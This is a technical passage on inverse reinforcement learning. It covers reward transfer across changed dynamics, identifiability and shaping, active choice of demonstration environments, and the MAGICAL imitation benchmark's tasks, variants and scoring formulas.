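Only about 5% of the largest cube overlaps with the original one. Even in that cube, carrying over BC-IRL's reward and training again scored 28 percentage points higher than carrying over its policy. With AIRL, carrying over the reward was much better than carrying over the policy at 40 cm but slightly worse at 55 cm, so the reward isn't always the better choice. The results were similar when Szot and colleagues left the original region out of the tests.

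The amount of training can also decide whether a reward passes a transfer test. In a smaller experiment, Szot and colleagues recorded a point approaching a central goal from four directions. AIRL learned an X-shaped reward that was high along the four demonstrated paths and low everywhere else. The researchers then trained new policies from starting positions off the X. After five million steps, AIRL's policies finished with an average squared distance from the goal of 0.53, compared with 0.04 for BC-IRL. After 15 million steps, AIRL's figure was down to 0.08. The reward was frozen throughout, but agents needed a long time to find the useful part of it. A failed reward-transfer test may therefore mean that the reward identifies the right goal but gives too little guidance toward it.

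### More changes, and changes to the goal

In the ant and maze tests, the demonstrator's goal stays the same. Running forward is a hard goal to misinterpret, however many legs the ant has. In Fu and colleagues' maze, the target doesn't move, so a reward for reaching its coordinates would work as well as a reward for reaching the target wherever it is. Szot and colleagues move the target, but the task is still to reach it. Each paper tests only a few changes, and none involves the colours, shapes or numbers of objects, which MAGICAL varies.

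Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, tried more changes, but only to gravity. They learned rewards on four standard running tasks and then drew 20 values for gravity, ranging from about half the Earth's to nearly twice. They trained the new policy with one of these values, picked at random, in each episode.

Luo and colleagues argue that shaping is only part of the reason adversarial rewards transfer badly. By the end of training, a GAIL classifier has long been trained to distinguish the demonstrator from a policy that is already good, and it may have lost the ability to judge a bad one. On HalfCheetah, they found that the final classifier gave higher rewards to poor runs than to good runs. A new policy starts out poor, so it needs correct feedback on poor runs. Fu and colleagues had partly guarded against this problem by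 keeping runs from the previous 20 rounds of training among the classifier's examples. Luo and colleagues' method, DARL, averages many classifiers saved during training and removes information that would let a classifier predict the next state.

They also tested the learned reward directly. After each update to the new policy, they checked whether the learned reward matched the true reward on whether the policy had improved. DARL's reward matched 91% to 94% of the time, depending on the task. AIRL's state-only reward matched 29% to 61% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Policies trained on DARL's reward did about as well as those trained on the true reward, and no worse than GAIL policies transferred directly.

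These results are several years old, but the original tasks are still in use. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark scores, has a page called *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Ant Leg 1,3 disabled (Target)*, which lists TraIRL, a method from January 2025, at 2918 and an expert at 3369. On its page *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped*, TRIRL, a method from May 2026, has a normalised score of 96, compared with 6 for AIRL. AIRL's results on such mazes now range from nearly perfect to nearly useless, probably as much because of how researchers trained it as because of the method itself.

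*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), a study of Arctic shipping routes, changes where the agent has to go. New policies were trained on frozen rewards, then tested on destinations held back from training. Policies trained on a neural-network variant of AIRL's reward reached these destinations in 59% of episodes, and those trained on AIRL's standard state-only reward in about 81%. Policies trained on GAIL's frozen classifier, which Fu and colleagues had considered unsuitable as a reward, succeeded in 62%, though results varied more between runs. A random policy succeeded in 9%. The classifier can therefore be of some use as a reward, at least when the destination changes rather than the effects of actions.

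*ConTraIRL* (2026) describes a test that combines both kinds of change. Its ants have zero to three legs disabled and travel in one of four directions, and the researchers hold back some combinations for testing. For example, an ant with its back right leg disabled goes left, right and backwards in training, then has to go forwards in the test. Training includes every injury and direction used in the test, but not the tested combinations. This test is harder to pass by repeating a known gait, and an ant could now plausibly go the wrong way.

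*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the maze, using sets of 100 mazes with random walls and the same rewards. An algorithm chooses which mazes the demonstrations take place in. With 20 demonstrations in mazes it chose, it did as well as with 100 spread evenly over the mazes. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. When such a maze is otherwise open, the simulated expert wanders at random, so the algorithm can infer that all the squares within reach are worth the same.

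## Testing learned rewards across many changed dynamics

The ant and maze tests each check a learned reward under one change, so the result depends partly on which change the researchers picked. In an environment small enough to describe completely, researchers can check the same reward under hundreds of changes and calculate how much performance it loses under each. They can also calculate how much the demonstrations could have revealed about the demonstrator's reward, which is never everything when the demonstrations come from a single environment.

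### Two doors

A smaller version of Fu and colleagues' three-state example shows why. A hallway has two buttons. Pressing "left" opens the door to room X, which is worth 1 to the demonstrator, and pressing "right" opens the door to room Y, which is worth 0. Each episode consists of pressing one button and entering the room it opens. The demonstrator presses "left".

A rival reward gives 1 for pressing "left" and nothing for entering room X. It predicts the same recordings as the true reward. If a builder then swaps the doors, the demonstrator will press "right" to reach X and still earn 1 under the true reward, but an agent trained on the rival reward will press "left", enter Y and earn 0.

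The rival is the true reward plus a shaping term. Because the rival is a reward for state-action pairs, its shaping bonus is an average over the states to which each action led in the old environment:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $P_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ led to state $s'$ before the swap. Let $\Phi$ be 1 in room X and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

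| | True reward | Average $\Phi$ of the next state | Minus $\Phi$ of this state | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing "left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pressing "right" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Being in X | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Being in Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the original doors, the point for pressing "left" exactly makes up for the missing point in X. After the swap, the rival still gives the point for "left", although "left" no longer leads to X. Recalculating the average for the new doors would move the point to "right", and the agent would choose correctly.

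$\Phi$ has one free number for each state. In a continuing task with 20 states and 5 actions, a reward is a table of 100 numbers, and demonstrations in one environment leave 20 independent combinations of those numbers undetermined. More demonstrations from the same environment don't determine any of these 20 combinations.

### Measuring the loss

To measure the damage, an evaluator chooses a set $\mathcal{P}$ of dynamics and calculates two policies for each member $P$: the best one for the true reward $r$ and the best one for the learned reward $\hat r$. The evaluator then scores both policies with the true reward and reports the largest gap:

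$$L(\hat r) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \Big[\, V_P\big(\pi_P(r)\big) - V_P\big(\pi_P(\hat r)\big) \Big]$$

$V_P(\pi)$ is the true reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average under $P$. For the rival, the gap is 0 with the original doors and 1 with the swapped doors, so the worst-case loss is 1. If the set held 99 buildings with the original doors and one with swapped doors, the average loss would be 0.01, but the worst-case loss would still be 1. The worst case is a sensible measure when nobody knows which building the agent will enter, but it is harsh because a single odd environment can determine the result.

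In these tests, the evaluator wrote the true reward, so they know it exactly and use it to score each policy. They also know every transition probability, so they can use a planner, an algorithm that calculates the best policy for a given reward, instead of training the agent. Each policy is then as good as its reward allows, so any loss is due to the reward. With the disabled ant, a low score could also mean that the new policy hadn't trained for long enough.

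### What a second environment reveals

Most of the theory assumes a demonstrator who usually picks the better action, but not always:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\eta\, Q(s,a)\big)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\eta$ sets how consistently they choose the better action. (The full theory adds a bonus for randomness to $Q$ and to $V$, which makes no difference in the hallway.) Some randomness helps the learner, because a demonstrator who always presses "left" shows that X is better than Y, but not by how much. If $\eta = 1$ and the demonstrator presses "left" 73% of the time, the two choices differ by 1 in $Q$.

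Let $b_L$ and $b_R$ be the rewards for pressing the two buttons, and $x$ and $y$ the rewards for the two rooms. With the original doors, the recordings give one equation:

$$(b_L + x) - (b_R + y) = 1$$

The true reward and the rival both satisfy it. With the doors swapped, the same demonstrator presses "left" only 27% of the time, which gives a second equation:

$$(b_L + y) - (b_R + x) = -1$$

The rival doesn't satisfy this equation, because it makes the left-hand side +1. Adding the equations gives $b_L = b_R$, and subtracting them gives $x - y = 1$. The learner can now determine that the demonstrator doesn't care which button they press and that X is worth one more than Y.

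An environment's *identifiable subspace* is the set of combinations of reward numbers that recordings from it can determine. The recordings contain no information about the rest, which consists of shaping terms and rewards in states the agent can't reach. A second environment helps if its identifiable subspace covers what the first one missed.

Cao and colleagues (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022) showed that two environments determine a reward up to a constant if and only if the only reward changes that leave behaviour the same in both are those that raise or lower every reward equally. This result assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's exact policy in each environment.

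### How different the environments must be

With a limited number of recordings, that condition isn't enough. Suppose the second building has the original doors, but "left" leads to Y by mistake 1% of the time. The condition still holds, but the left-hand sides of the two equations now differ by only $0.01\,(x - y)$, so the learner has to multiply the measured difference by 100 to find out how much better X is than Y. An error of 0.01 in that difference could make X look worthless.

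*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a more severe example with one good state and one neutral state. The demonstrator's actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second, so the opposite of the true reward explains the recordings almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in the good state, a policy based on the reversed reward tends to leave it.

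They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle between the two environments' sets of shaping terms. The sets always share the constants, so the first angle between them is zero, and the second, $\theta_2$, is the one that matters. The guarantee has these conditions:

- The demonstrator gives every action some probability, in the particular way the theory assumes.
- Every state has at least some minimum chance of a visit, whatever the policy.
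- The demonstrator is nearly optimal under the learned reward in both environments, and falls short by at most $\hat\varepsilon$.

The loss in any environment with the same states and actions is then at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{C\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

If the angle shrinks from 60 degrees to 6, this bound becomes about 90 times worse. The constant $C$ also tends to be large, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge. For the usual kind of randomness, one of its factors is the number of actions raised to the power $2 + 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 17 million with four actions and $\gamma = 0.9$. They note that the bound covers the worst case. The formula is probably more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting a loss.

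They also give a guarantee for demonstrations from one environment, but it is useful only for dynamics close to the original. Part of the guaranteed error bound remains no matter how many demonstrations the learner gets.

Their experiment uses a grid in which wind sometimes pushes the agent one square too far. The demonstrations come from two versions, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, with 1,000 to a million from each. The researchers test the learned reward with a south wind, and also with no wind but with the effects of the actions rotated, the grid's equivalent of swapping the doors. Stronger winds make the two demonstration environments more different, and as the theory predicts, the learned reward is then closer to the true one and the loss is lower in both tests. Even the smallest data set had far more demonstrations than most people would be willing to record.

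AIRL's state-only reward can avoid the ambiguity with a single environment, but only by excluding preferences about actions, such as a penalty for motor effort. With demonstrations from a second environment, the reward can include such preferences.

### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

If the choice of environments matters this much, it makes sense to let the learner choose. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this one round at a time. The learner keeps a probability for each candidate reward $R$. For each available environment $T$, it finds the policy with the smallest average loss over the candidates, and it asks for the next demonstration where that loss is largest:

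$$\max_{T}\; \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\, V^{*}_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T} \,\big]$$

$V^{*}_{R,T}$ is the best value anyone could achieve in $T$ if $R$ were the true reward, and $V^{\pi}_{R,T}$ is what policy $\pi$ achieves. Suppose a learner in the hallway gives the true reward and the rival a 50% chance each. With the original doors, pressing "left" is best under both, so the expected loss is 0. With the doors swapped, the rewards disagree and every policy has an expected loss of 0.5. The learner therefore asks for a demonstration with the doors swapped, which is the one that can settle the question. (The paper itself considers only rewards for states, which excludes the rival, but other ambiguities remain.)

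One of these ambiguities appears in a maze with lava and three goals. The demonstrator always walks to the nearest goal, so demonstrations from one maze contain no information about the other two goals. Kleine Buening and colleagues let the learner place obstacles and gave it two demonstrations in each maze it designed. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and the lava. Learners that stayed in one maze or placed obstacles at random missed some of the goals.

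Another experiment set separate limits on how much the demonstration environments and the test environments could vary. The researchers generated a random base environment with 50 states and 4 actions. In the demonstration environments, at most a quarter of the probability for any state and action could shift to different next states. The researchers raised the limit for the 500 test environments step by step. The two sets had only the base environment in common. The learner received one demonstration in each of ten rounds.

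The learner that chose its environments had a lower average loss than one that picked them at random or one that always used the base environment. Loss rose for all three as the test environments moved further from the base. When tested in the base environment itself, the learner that chose its environments still did slightly better than the one that had seen only that environment, so varied demonstrations evidently didn't worsen performance in the original setting.

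### Results with simulated robots

Kleine Buening and colleagues also applied the idea to a continuous maze and three simulated robots. For each task, they built 20 demonstration environments and 10 separate test environments, varying the walls in the maze, and gravity and body features for the robots. Every method got 50 demonstrations. Methods that used several environments spread these over ten mazes or five versions of the robot.

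The table gives average scores on the test environments, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. AIRL learns a reward, which is used to train a new policy in each test environment, whereas the other three methods reuse the policy they learned in training. RIME trains a single policy to imitate demonstrations from several environments.

| Method | Demonstrations from | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
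|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | Chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| AIRL | Random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| AIRL | One environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| RIME | Random environments | −52 | 53 | −11 | −4 |
| GAIL | One environment | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 |
| BC | One environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

On Hopper and HalfCheetah, using several environments raised scores, but choosing them carefully added nothing. Random choice scored slightly higher than careful choice, though the gaps are within the margin of error. In the maze, random choice was no better than a single environment, while careful choice raised the score by 18 points. Careful choice also raised the 25th-percentile score across the test mazes to about 52, compared with about 30 for the other two versions of AIRL.

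In the maze, adding demonstrations hardly improved AIRL when they all came from one environment. When they came from different, chosen environments, AIRL reached about 65% of expert performance after 25 demonstrations and then levelled off.

On Swimmer, BC and GAIL beat every learned reward and scored above the experts, even though they were trained in only one environment and did no further training. The changes to gravity and the body evidently didn't require the robot to swim very differently, so an agent that had only copied the movements could pass the test.

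### A rule with a guarantee

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a different rule for choosing environments and proves how fast the loss falls. The learner estimates how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour in each environment would respond to a small change in the reward. If a change wouldn't affect behaviour in an environment, demonstrations there give no information about that change. The learner adds up the information from its demonstrations so far, then picks the environment that offers the most information about the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain.

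These estimates depend on a rough idea of the reward, so the learner first goes through a warm-up in which it visits the available environments in turn. After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the worst-case loss over the available environments is at most proportional to

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m}$$

$d_U$ is the number of independent reward combinations that the environments can together reveal, and $d_\star$ is a related number that also reflects noise in the demonstrations. Doubling the number of rounds halves the bound. Adding more environments to choose from lengthens the warm-up but doesn't worsen the bound.

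For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term for anything that matters there but could not be learned from the available environments. If "left" leads to X in every available building, no number of demonstrations in them will prepare the agent for a building where the doors are swapped. An agent in the MAGICAL benchmark has a similar problem because all its demonstrations come from one setting.

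The guarantee applies only if the warm-up is long enough and takes up at most half of the rounds. Under the paper's experimental settings, a long enough warm-up would require more than a billion demonstrations, but the experiments used 100. The researchers call this condition conservative and set the warm-up to a third of the budget. The experiments therefore support the selection rule but don't test the proven rate.

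In the main experiment, the environments have 20 states and 5 actions. The learner can choose among ten of them and sees one 100-step demonstration per round. After 100 rounds, the researchers calculate the worst-case loss over 1,000 new environments. They also control how much the ten environments differ. In some sets the differences are even, and in others a few environments are unlike the rest. The table gives the loss multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

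| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative environment, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Most informative environment, after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| BC in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

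In the evenly varied sets, almost all of the benefit came from seeing more than one environment. Taking environments in turn cut the loss from 18.18 to 3.15, while choosing them well cut it only a little further, to 2.86. Choosing well mattered more in the uneven sets, where taking environments in turn used many demonstrations on ones with little left to learn from.

In both kinds of set, a reward learned in one environment did worse than a policy copied from one environment. This result qualifies Arora and Doshi's view that rewards transfer better than policies. A learner that recalculates its policy for each new environment also acts on the errors in its reward, so a copied policy can do better.

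The angle between environments predicted these results poorly. In the paper's measurements, the average second angle was 0.03 radians in the evenly varied sets and 0.57 in the uneven ones, yet the even sets led to much better rewards. This may be because ten environments together reveal more about the reward than any two of them do, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that their bound may be loose for more than two.

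The fivefold reduction in demonstrations on the random mazes came from the version without a warm-up, which the proof doesn't cover. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Choosing all the mazes in advance did worse than choosing them one at a time, so the learner apparently needs to adjust its choices as it goes.

### The demonstrator

All of this depends on a model of how the demonstrator behaves. In the experiments for *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the demonstrator is a program that follows the assumed formula with $\eta = 20$, and the learner knows that value.

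A wrong value of $\eta$ is not always serious. Suppose the learner assumes $\eta = 1$ but the demonstrator is twice as consistent and presses "left" 88% of the time. The learner concludes that X is worth 2 more than Y instead of 1, but it still prefers the correct room. In general, a wrong $\eta$ or a slightly mistaken demonstrator adds an error that more demonstrations can't remove. For a wrong $\eta$, the upper bound on this error grows with the square of the mismatch. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that their Bayesian version can estimate the demonstrator's consistency along with the reward.

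The problem is more serious if people don't behave like the formula at all. The mazes with every goal walled off were informative only because the simulated demonstrator wanders at random in them. A person in such a maze would more likely stand still or give up, and the learner could infer a preference for standing still. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that such mazes reveal nothing about a human demonstrator's reward, which seems more realistic.

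The learner also has to know how much the demonstrator cares about later rewards. Suppose a demonstrator takes a prize worth 1 within reach and ignores a prize worth 2 three steps further away. With a discount factor of 0.7, this is the right choice, because the distant prize is worth only about 0.69 when the demonstrator chooses. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.9 will conclude that the distant prize is worth less than 1.37 before discounting. If somebody later puts both prizes within reach, the learner may well choose the wrong one.

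Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study several experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. They show that if the learner assumes the wrong factors, either no reward reproduces the experts' behaviour, or exactly one does (up to a constant), and it may not be the true one. The first case is better because the learner can tell that something is wrong. In experiments with more than two experts, only a small range of discount factors was compatible with any reward, so extra experts can expose a mistaken assumption as well as narrow down the reward.

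### The planner and the features

The methods also need a planner that can solve every environment, and they run it many times. The learner in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes 100 small steps to update its estimate once, and at each step it solves every environment it has chosen so far. This takes little computation with 20 or 49 states. For the simulated robots, each solution requires training a policy by reinforcement learning, and Kleine Buening and colleagues needed half a day to a full day on one machine for five rounds. They also found AIRL's estimates unstable. Once training replaces exact planning, a low score can again come from a poorly trained policy, so the test loses its main advantage over the ant experiment.

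Finally, the proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. This doesn't restrict the experiments, where every state-action pair is its own feature, so any reward fits. But the learned reward is then a table with a separate entry for each pair, which can't generalise to new states. The paper counts the starting state as part of the dynamics, so a kitchen where the owner puts away a white cup instead of a blue one is another environment. Ten recordings with blue cups wouldn't help an agent learn the reward for white ones.

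A shorter list of features would let the learner generalise, but a person has to write that list. If it includes "on the shelf with cups of its colour" and "on the lower shelf", the learner can request one demonstration with a white cup to find out which the owner cares about. If the list leaves out colour, the learner can't represent a preference for grouping cups by colour, whichever kitchens it chooses.

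## How the MAGICAL benchmark is built

Being able to ask for demonstrations in several environments helps a learner, but most household robots would not have that option. An owner is more likely to record a few demonstrations in one room and expect the robot to manage elsewhere. Toyer and colleagues built MAGICAL (Multitask Assessment of Generalisation in Imitative Control Algorithms) to test agents under this limitation. A person demonstrates each task in a single setting, and the evaluator then runs the agent in settings where the colours, shapes, positions, number of objects or physics differ.

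### Tasks, variants and scores

Each MAGICAL task $\mathcal{T}$ consists of a score function $S$, one demonstration variant $v^D$ and a set of test variants. Each variant $v$ has three parts of its own:

$$\mathcal{T} = \big(S,\; v^D,\; \{v_1,\dots,v_n\}\big), \qquad v = (p_0,\; p_\rho,\; H)$$

- $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. Before each episode, the simulator draws an arrangement of the robot and the objects from it. The demonstration variant has only one possible arrangement, so every demonstration of a task begins in the same way.
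- $p_\rho$ is the distribution of hidden dynamics. The simulator draws a list of numbers, $\rho$, that sets things like friction and the strength of the robot's motors. The agent can't observe these numbers, though it can see how things move.
- $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode. It is the same for all variants of a task, so an agent can't pick up hints about the goal from when an episode ends, as it can on Hopper.

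None of the variants includes a reward. Only the evaluator uses the score function, which takes a whole trajectory and returns a number between 0, for a robot that does nothing, and 1, for a perfect demonstrator. All variants of a task share one score function, on the assumption that the demonstrator wants the same thing in every setting.

Scoring the whole trajectory allows for preferences that depend on what happened earlier. In the FixColour task, several coloured regions each contain one block, and one block doesn't match its region's colour. The robot should push that block into open space and leave the others alone. Suppose the misplaced block is blue and sits in a red region, while an identical blue block sits in a blue region. A robot might knock the correctly placed block into the open and push the misplaced one into the blue region. The final state would look like a success, with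 the red region empty, one blue block in the blue region and the other in the open. The robot would still score 0, because every other region must contain its original block, and the evaluator can check this only by looking back at the start.

All eight scores depend only on the last frame, except that FindDupe also requires one particular block to be where it started. A robot can scatter the blocks, put them back and still score 1. In MoveToRegion, the robot is supposed to drive into a region and stay there, but it gets full marks even if it enters just before time runs out. MAGICAL therefore tests preferences about outcomes, not about how the robot reaches them. None of the eight tasks penalizes rough handling, though an evaluator could add one that does without changing the formal set-up.

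### The robot and its surroundings

Every task takes place in the same flat, square workspace, two units wide. It contains a robot with a gripper and, depending on the task, blocks and goal regions. Blocks are squares, pentagons, stars or circles in red, green, blue or yellow, and the robot can push them. Goal regions are coloured rectangles on the floor that the robot can drive over but not move.

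Eight times a second, the agent chooses one of 18 actions. Each action combines a movement (forward, back or stopped), a turn (left, right or none) and a gripper setting (squeezed or open). Real robots usually have continuous controls, but Toyer and colleagues chose discrete ones so that people could give demonstrations on an ordinary keyboard.

The agent's input is the four most recent camera frames, each 96 pixels square, which cover about half a second. By default, the camera follows the robot and turns with it. Toyer and colleagues found that this view made training faster and improved generalisation, but it often leaves part of the workspace out of sight. That could be a handicap in a task that involves every block, since the agent has no record of a block it last saw more than half a second ago. The software also offers a fixed view of the whole workspace and a combination of the two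 views.

Toyer and colleagues recorded 25 demonstrations of each task themselves and deliberately used several strategies. When sorting blocks by colour, for example, they built the clusters in different places and in different orders. Each training run in their experiments used ten demonstrations, picked at random. Ten varied recordings contain more information than ten near-identical ones, because a rule like "put the red blocks at the top left" won't fit if the red cluster ends up somewhere else in another recording. But the starting arrangement never changes, so the recordings don't show what the demonstrator would have done with other colours or positions.

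### The eight tasks

The table lists the tasks from shortest to longest, and says whether the colours and shapes of objects affect what the demonstrator wants.

| Task | Goal | Time limit | Colour matters | Shape matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToRegion | Drive into the goal region and stay there | 5 s | No | No blocks |
| FixColour | Push the one block that doesn't match its region out into open space | 7.5 s | Yes | No |
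| MoveToCorner | Push the only block from the bottom right corner to the top left | 10 s | No | No |
| FindDupe | Find a duplicate of the block in the goal region and push it in too | 12.5 s | Yes | Yes |
| MatchRegions | Push all blocks of the goal region's colour into it, and no others | 15 s | Yes | No |
| MakeLine | Arrange all the blocks in a line | 22.5 s | No | No |
| ClusterColour | Sort the blocks into one cluster per colour | 40 s | Yes | No |
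| ClusterShape | Sort the blocks into one cluster per shape | 40 s | No | Yes |

The tasks overlap on purpose. Most involve pushing blocks, and several involve comparing colours or shapes, so an agent could use demonstrations of one task as background knowledge for another. Researchers can also use only some of the tasks. Chen, Toyer and colleagues used three in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* to cover a range of difficulty, from MoveToRegion, the easiest, to MatchRegions, the hardest.

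Toyer and colleagues also wanted existing methods to be able to solve each task in its demonstration variant, so that the changed settings would be the main difficulty. One NeurIPS reviewer objected that a new benchmark should be beyond current methods, but raised the paper's score after learning that this requirement didn't apply to the test variants. The requirement is sensible because an agent that can't sort the blocks in the original setting can't show whether it would sort them correctly in another. The ClusterColour task doesn't meet it, since neither BC nor GAIL scored above 0.2 even in the demonstration variant.

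The score functions also need exact definitions of words like "corner" and "line". In MoveToCorner, the score depends on how far the block is from the top left corner. A block pushed halfway along the diagonal scores 0, one pushed three-quarters of the way scores 1, and the score rises steadily in between.

In MakeLine, a block counts as part of a line if it lies within 0.18 units of a straight line between two blocks and no more than 0.42 units from its neighbours along that line. A line that contains every block scores 1, a line that leaves out one block scores 0.5, and anything else scores 0. Four blocks in a straight row with gaps of half a unit therefore score 0, although most people would call them a line. The demonstrations could at best suggest this spacing limit. An agent that copies the demonstrators' spacing should stay within it, but one that has learned the general idea of a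 line might not.

The two clustering tasks use a measure of how clearly the groups are separated. The evaluator finds the average position of all blocks of each colour (or shape), which serves as that group's centre. A block at position $x_b$ in group $a$, with centre $x_a$, counts as correctly placed if

$$\lVert x_b - x_a \rVert^2 < \tfrac{1}{3}\, \min_{a' \neq a} \lVert x_b - x_{a'} \rVert^2$$

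A block therefore passes only if its distance to its own group's centre is less than about 58% of its distance to the nearest other centre. If $f$ is the fraction of blocks that pass, the score is 0 for $f$ up to one half and $2f - 1$ above that, so nine correct blocks out of twelve score 0.5. The higher cutoff of one half probably keeps a robot from earning credit for blocks that already happened to be near each other.

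### Seven ways to change the setting

Each test variant changes the demonstration setting in a particular way, and an agent that has learned the demonstrator's preferences should do well on all of them.

| Variant | What changes | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter | The robot and objects shift or turn by up to 5% of the possible range | The agent has memorised a sequence of actions |
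| Layout | The robot and blocks start anywhere, and the goal regions change position and size | The agent relies on where things were in the demonstrations |
| Colour | Objects get new colours | The agent reacts to colour when it should ignore it, or the reverse |
| Shape | Blocks get new shapes | The agent reacts to shape when it should ignore it, or the reverse |
| CountPlus | The number of blocks changes, along with their positions, colours and shapes | The agent can't handle a larger or smaller version of the task |
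| Dynamics | Friction and motor strength change slightly | The agent's movements depend on particular physics |
| All | Every change that applies to the task | The agent can't handle the changes in combination |

MAGICAL has 52 test environments across eight tasks, not counting four missing combinations. Each is a separate Gym environment, so researchers can run existing code on it.

The Colour variant shows the benefit of separate variants most clearly. All the objects start where they did in the demonstrations, so if an agent does worse than in the demonstration variant, the new colours must be responsible. Fu and colleagues' disabled ant test gives a single score for one change to the ant's body. With MAGICAL, an evaluator can find out, for example, that the same agent copes with new shapes and slippery floors but fails when the blocks move.

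CountPlus is harder to interpret because it also randomises the layout, colours and shapes (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020, *Multitask Assessment of Generalisation in Imitative Control Algorithms (MAGICAL)*, the software documentation). An agent that fails on Layout will almost certainly fail on CountPlus too, whether or not it could cope with an extra block. The same is true of All. A low score is evidence of how the agent handles a change in the number of blocks (for CountPlus) or combined changes (for All) only if the agent has done well on the simpler variants.

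The variants also differ in how much they reveal about preferences. Jitter and Dynamics don't change the desired outcome and require small corrections in how the robot moves, so they mostly test skill. Layout requires quite different movements. If a robot spins without reaching a region that has moved, it may have misunderstood the goal or may not know how to drive there, and the score doesn't show which. Colour and Shape change the desired outcome in some tasks but not in others.

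### Colour as a distraction and as an instruction

In MoveToCorner, the block goes to the top left corner whatever its colour, so the robot should act as before when the colour changes. In MatchRegions, the colours determine which blocks belong in the region, so the robot may have to push different blocks.

Suppose the demonstrations of MatchRegions show a yellow region, and the demonstrator always pushes the two yellow blocks into it. At least three rules fit:

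- **Matching:** push in the blocks that have the same colour as the region.
- **Yellow:** push in the yellow blocks.
- **Position:** push in whatever is in those two places.

If the Colour variant then turns the region and two other blocks blue, and the blocks in the old places red and yellow, the three rules lead to different final arrangements. The objects have not moved, so a robot that has learned the yellow rule or the position rule can still reach and push the blocks its rule selects, and may well carry out the wrong task competently.

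The same comparison in MoveToCorner gives a weaker result. A robot that repeats a memorised movement will pass, because the block's starting position and destination don't change. A high score therefore shows that the new colour didn't disturb the robot, which is all the variant is meant to test, but not that the robot understood what the demonstrator wanted.

Colour matters in four of the suite's eight tasks. A developer could train an agent to ignore colour, for instance by showing it only black-and-white images. If the agent could still see the objects, it would do just as well on MoveToRegion, MoveToCorner, MakeLine and ClusterShape, but it couldn't reliably solve MatchRegions, FindDupe, FixColour or ClusterColour. Researchers therefore can't get a good overall result just by making agents insensitive to change.

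ClusterColour and ClusterShape make the cleanest comparison because both start with mixed blocks and have the same time limit and scoring rule. The agent can learn which task it is doing only from the demonstrations. The Colour variant, which changes the blocks' colours, leaves the correct groups unchanged in ClusterShape but requires new ones in ClusterColour.

### Partial credit

The score for MatchRegions combines two things the demonstrator cares about, getting the right blocks in and keeping the wrong ones out:

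$$S = \frac{\text{target blocks in the region}}{\text{all target blocks}} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{wrong blocks in the region}}{\text{all blocks in the region}}\right)$$

Target blocks are those of the region's colour. If there are three of them, and the robot finishes with two in the region along with one wrong block, the score is

$$\frac{2}{3} \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{3}\right) = \frac{4}{9} \approx 0.44$$

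Without the wrong block, it would be 0.67. Other results for a workspace with three target blocks and three wrong ones are as follows:

| In the region at the end | Share of targets | Penalty factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 targets | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 targets, 1 wrong block | 1 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| 2 targets | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 targets, 3 wrong blocks | 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 2 targets, 1 wrong block | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.44 |
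| 1 target | 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 wrong blocks | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Partial credit shows whether an agent is getting closer to completing the full task, which is useful when few agents complete it. But the score doesn't measure how well the agent understood the task. A robot that ignores colour and pushes all six blocks into the region scores 0.50, more than a robot that pushes in two of the three target blocks and one wrong block.

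The formula can also give a skill failure and a goal failure the same score. Suppose a workspace has two target blocks. One robot goes for the right blocks but runs out of time after pushing in the first, and scores 1/2. Another pushes in both targets and two wrong blocks because it never learned that colour matters, and also scores 1/2. To tell which happened, the evaluator has to look at the two factors separately or watch the recordings.

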